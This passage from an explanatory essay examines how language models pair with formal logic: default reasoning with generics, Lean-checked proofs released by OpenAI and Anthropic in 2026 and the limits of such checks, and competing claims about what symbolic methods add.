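Chalkidis and colleagues argue that basing the answer on a valid proof ensures that it is not a hallucination. This holds for the step from recorded facts to advice, but the model can record the facts wrongly. If a citizen writes that an infected sister stays over most weekends, and the model records that they live together, the engine gives advice meant for someone who lives with an infected person. People also have to keep the rules up to date, and the Danish government revised its Covid-19 guideline often.

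### Language models and the penguin problem

Translation is harder when the text contains defaults. James Kirkpatrick and Rachel Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with sentences such as "birds fly". Several of the strongest models handled many of the patterns well, but most models either treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or failed to distinguish conclusions that new information could overturn from strict deductions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11% among models that had scored above 75% without it.

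Translating "birds fly" as "all birds fly" is a serious mistake when a theorem prover then reasons from the translation, because a single penguin makes the premises contradictory. To avoid this, the model has to recognize that the sentence is a default, a rule that allows exceptions, and write it in a nonmonotonic language such as Reiter's default logic.

Models can also give up a default for no reason. *Are LLMs Classical or Nonmonotonic Reasoners?* (Alina Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) found that seven models changed their answers about such generalizations after reading irrelevant facts, such as that lions have manes. In Reiter's logic, a fact about lions cannot block a default about birds unless the axioms connect the two. The models in both studies are at least a year old, and since the best already did well, their successors probably make fewer of these mistakes.

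### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Learned models and logic have worked best together in mathematics. Mathematicians stipulate their premises as axioms and definitions, so nobody has to check whether they are still true. A model can search for a proof by any method and then write it in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker verifies every step.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves about 400 papers for people to check by reading.

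Anthropic followed on November 30 with four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record (December 2026) reports that Lean had checked the proofs. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

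When a checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug. Running a second, independent checker reduces that risk. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the model or follow its argument. The day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A checker rejects a formal proof if one of its steps contains such an error, but if the error is in the statement to be proved, the checker accepts a correct proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

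The checker also cannot verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, so that division always has a result. The statement "There is a number $x$ with $1/x = 0$" is false in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean it has a one-line proof, with $x = 0$. A statement's assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. Someone also has to check whether the proof file contains an additional axiom or a placeholder for a missing step, both of which Lean can list.

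Such mistakes are common even among experts. In *ReForm*, Guoxin Chen and colleagues (2025) found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the formal statements that people had written for existing collections of problems. The best model tested in *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) produced a formal statement equivalent to the reference on its first attempt for only 40.5% of the problems in one collection, although the equivalence test was strict and missed some correct answers. People can still concentrate on checking a theorem's statement and definitions, which takes much less work than reading its proof.

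A checked theorem may also leave the practical question open. The main result in Anthropic's lattice papers is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems faster than expected. Whether it threatens encryption in use depends on whether the standards rely on those problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm does not break the two main US standards.

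Formal proofs need some maintenance. Lean's library keeps changing, and an update can break the code of an old proof. But the theorem remains true, and the old code still passes with the old version of the library.

### Two claims about what logic can add

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, argue that more data and training will never make a network as reliable as logic. They tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms of the syllogism, an argument with two premises such as "all X are Y" and "no Y are Z". When random strings replaced the words, all its decisions were correct, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. They also trained a network that reads syllogisms from pictures of circles. Its accuracy on random pictures rose from 56% to 97.8% over 19 rounds of training on its own mistakes, then stopped improving.

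One of their arguments is that a language model cannot give two valid conclusions a probability of 1 each, because it has to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible next words. In Aristotle's logic, for example, both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow from "all A are B" and "all B are C". But these probabilities are for what to write next, not for whether a conclusion is true. A model can write both conclusions in turn, or answer "valid" with near certainty when asked about each.

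Dong and colleagues also argue that training stops once every answer is right, even if the explanations are wrong. That applies when training rewards only the answer. If training instead rewards proofs that pass a checker, a faulty step counts as a failure. The formal proofs of 2026 show that models can produce long arguments in which every step is valid. It remains true that a perfect test score does not guarantee that the next answer will be right, whereas a sound proof procedure has been proved never to derive a false conclusion from true premises. A model whose proofs must pass a checker has the same guarantee for any problem it states correctly.

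The opposite claim is that symbolic methods have little left to add. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to search and learning, which improve as computers get faster. Vityaev and Mantsivoda, two mathematicians who favor symbolic models, concede much of this in *Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025). They write that logic-based methods have not come close to the results of neural networks, and that formal inference is for writing down and verifying results that people have already found by intuition. They consider the inability to learn the decisive fault of logic-based methods.

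Results in mathematics suggest that learned models can find proofs without working in formal logic. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the formal language Lean. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score with proofs in ordinary language. Formal verification is still important, however, because one model can produce 722 manuscripts for a single release, far more than referees can read in a reasonable time.

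Vityaev and Mantsivoda would still use logic to give a system a consistent, readable model of its subject, built from facts and from causal rules learned from data. HYDRA is a small example of how such a model can learn. The repair to its model of the cart took nine steps, and a person can read it as a statement about mass. But HYDRA could make such repairs only to the numbers its designers had marked as changeable.
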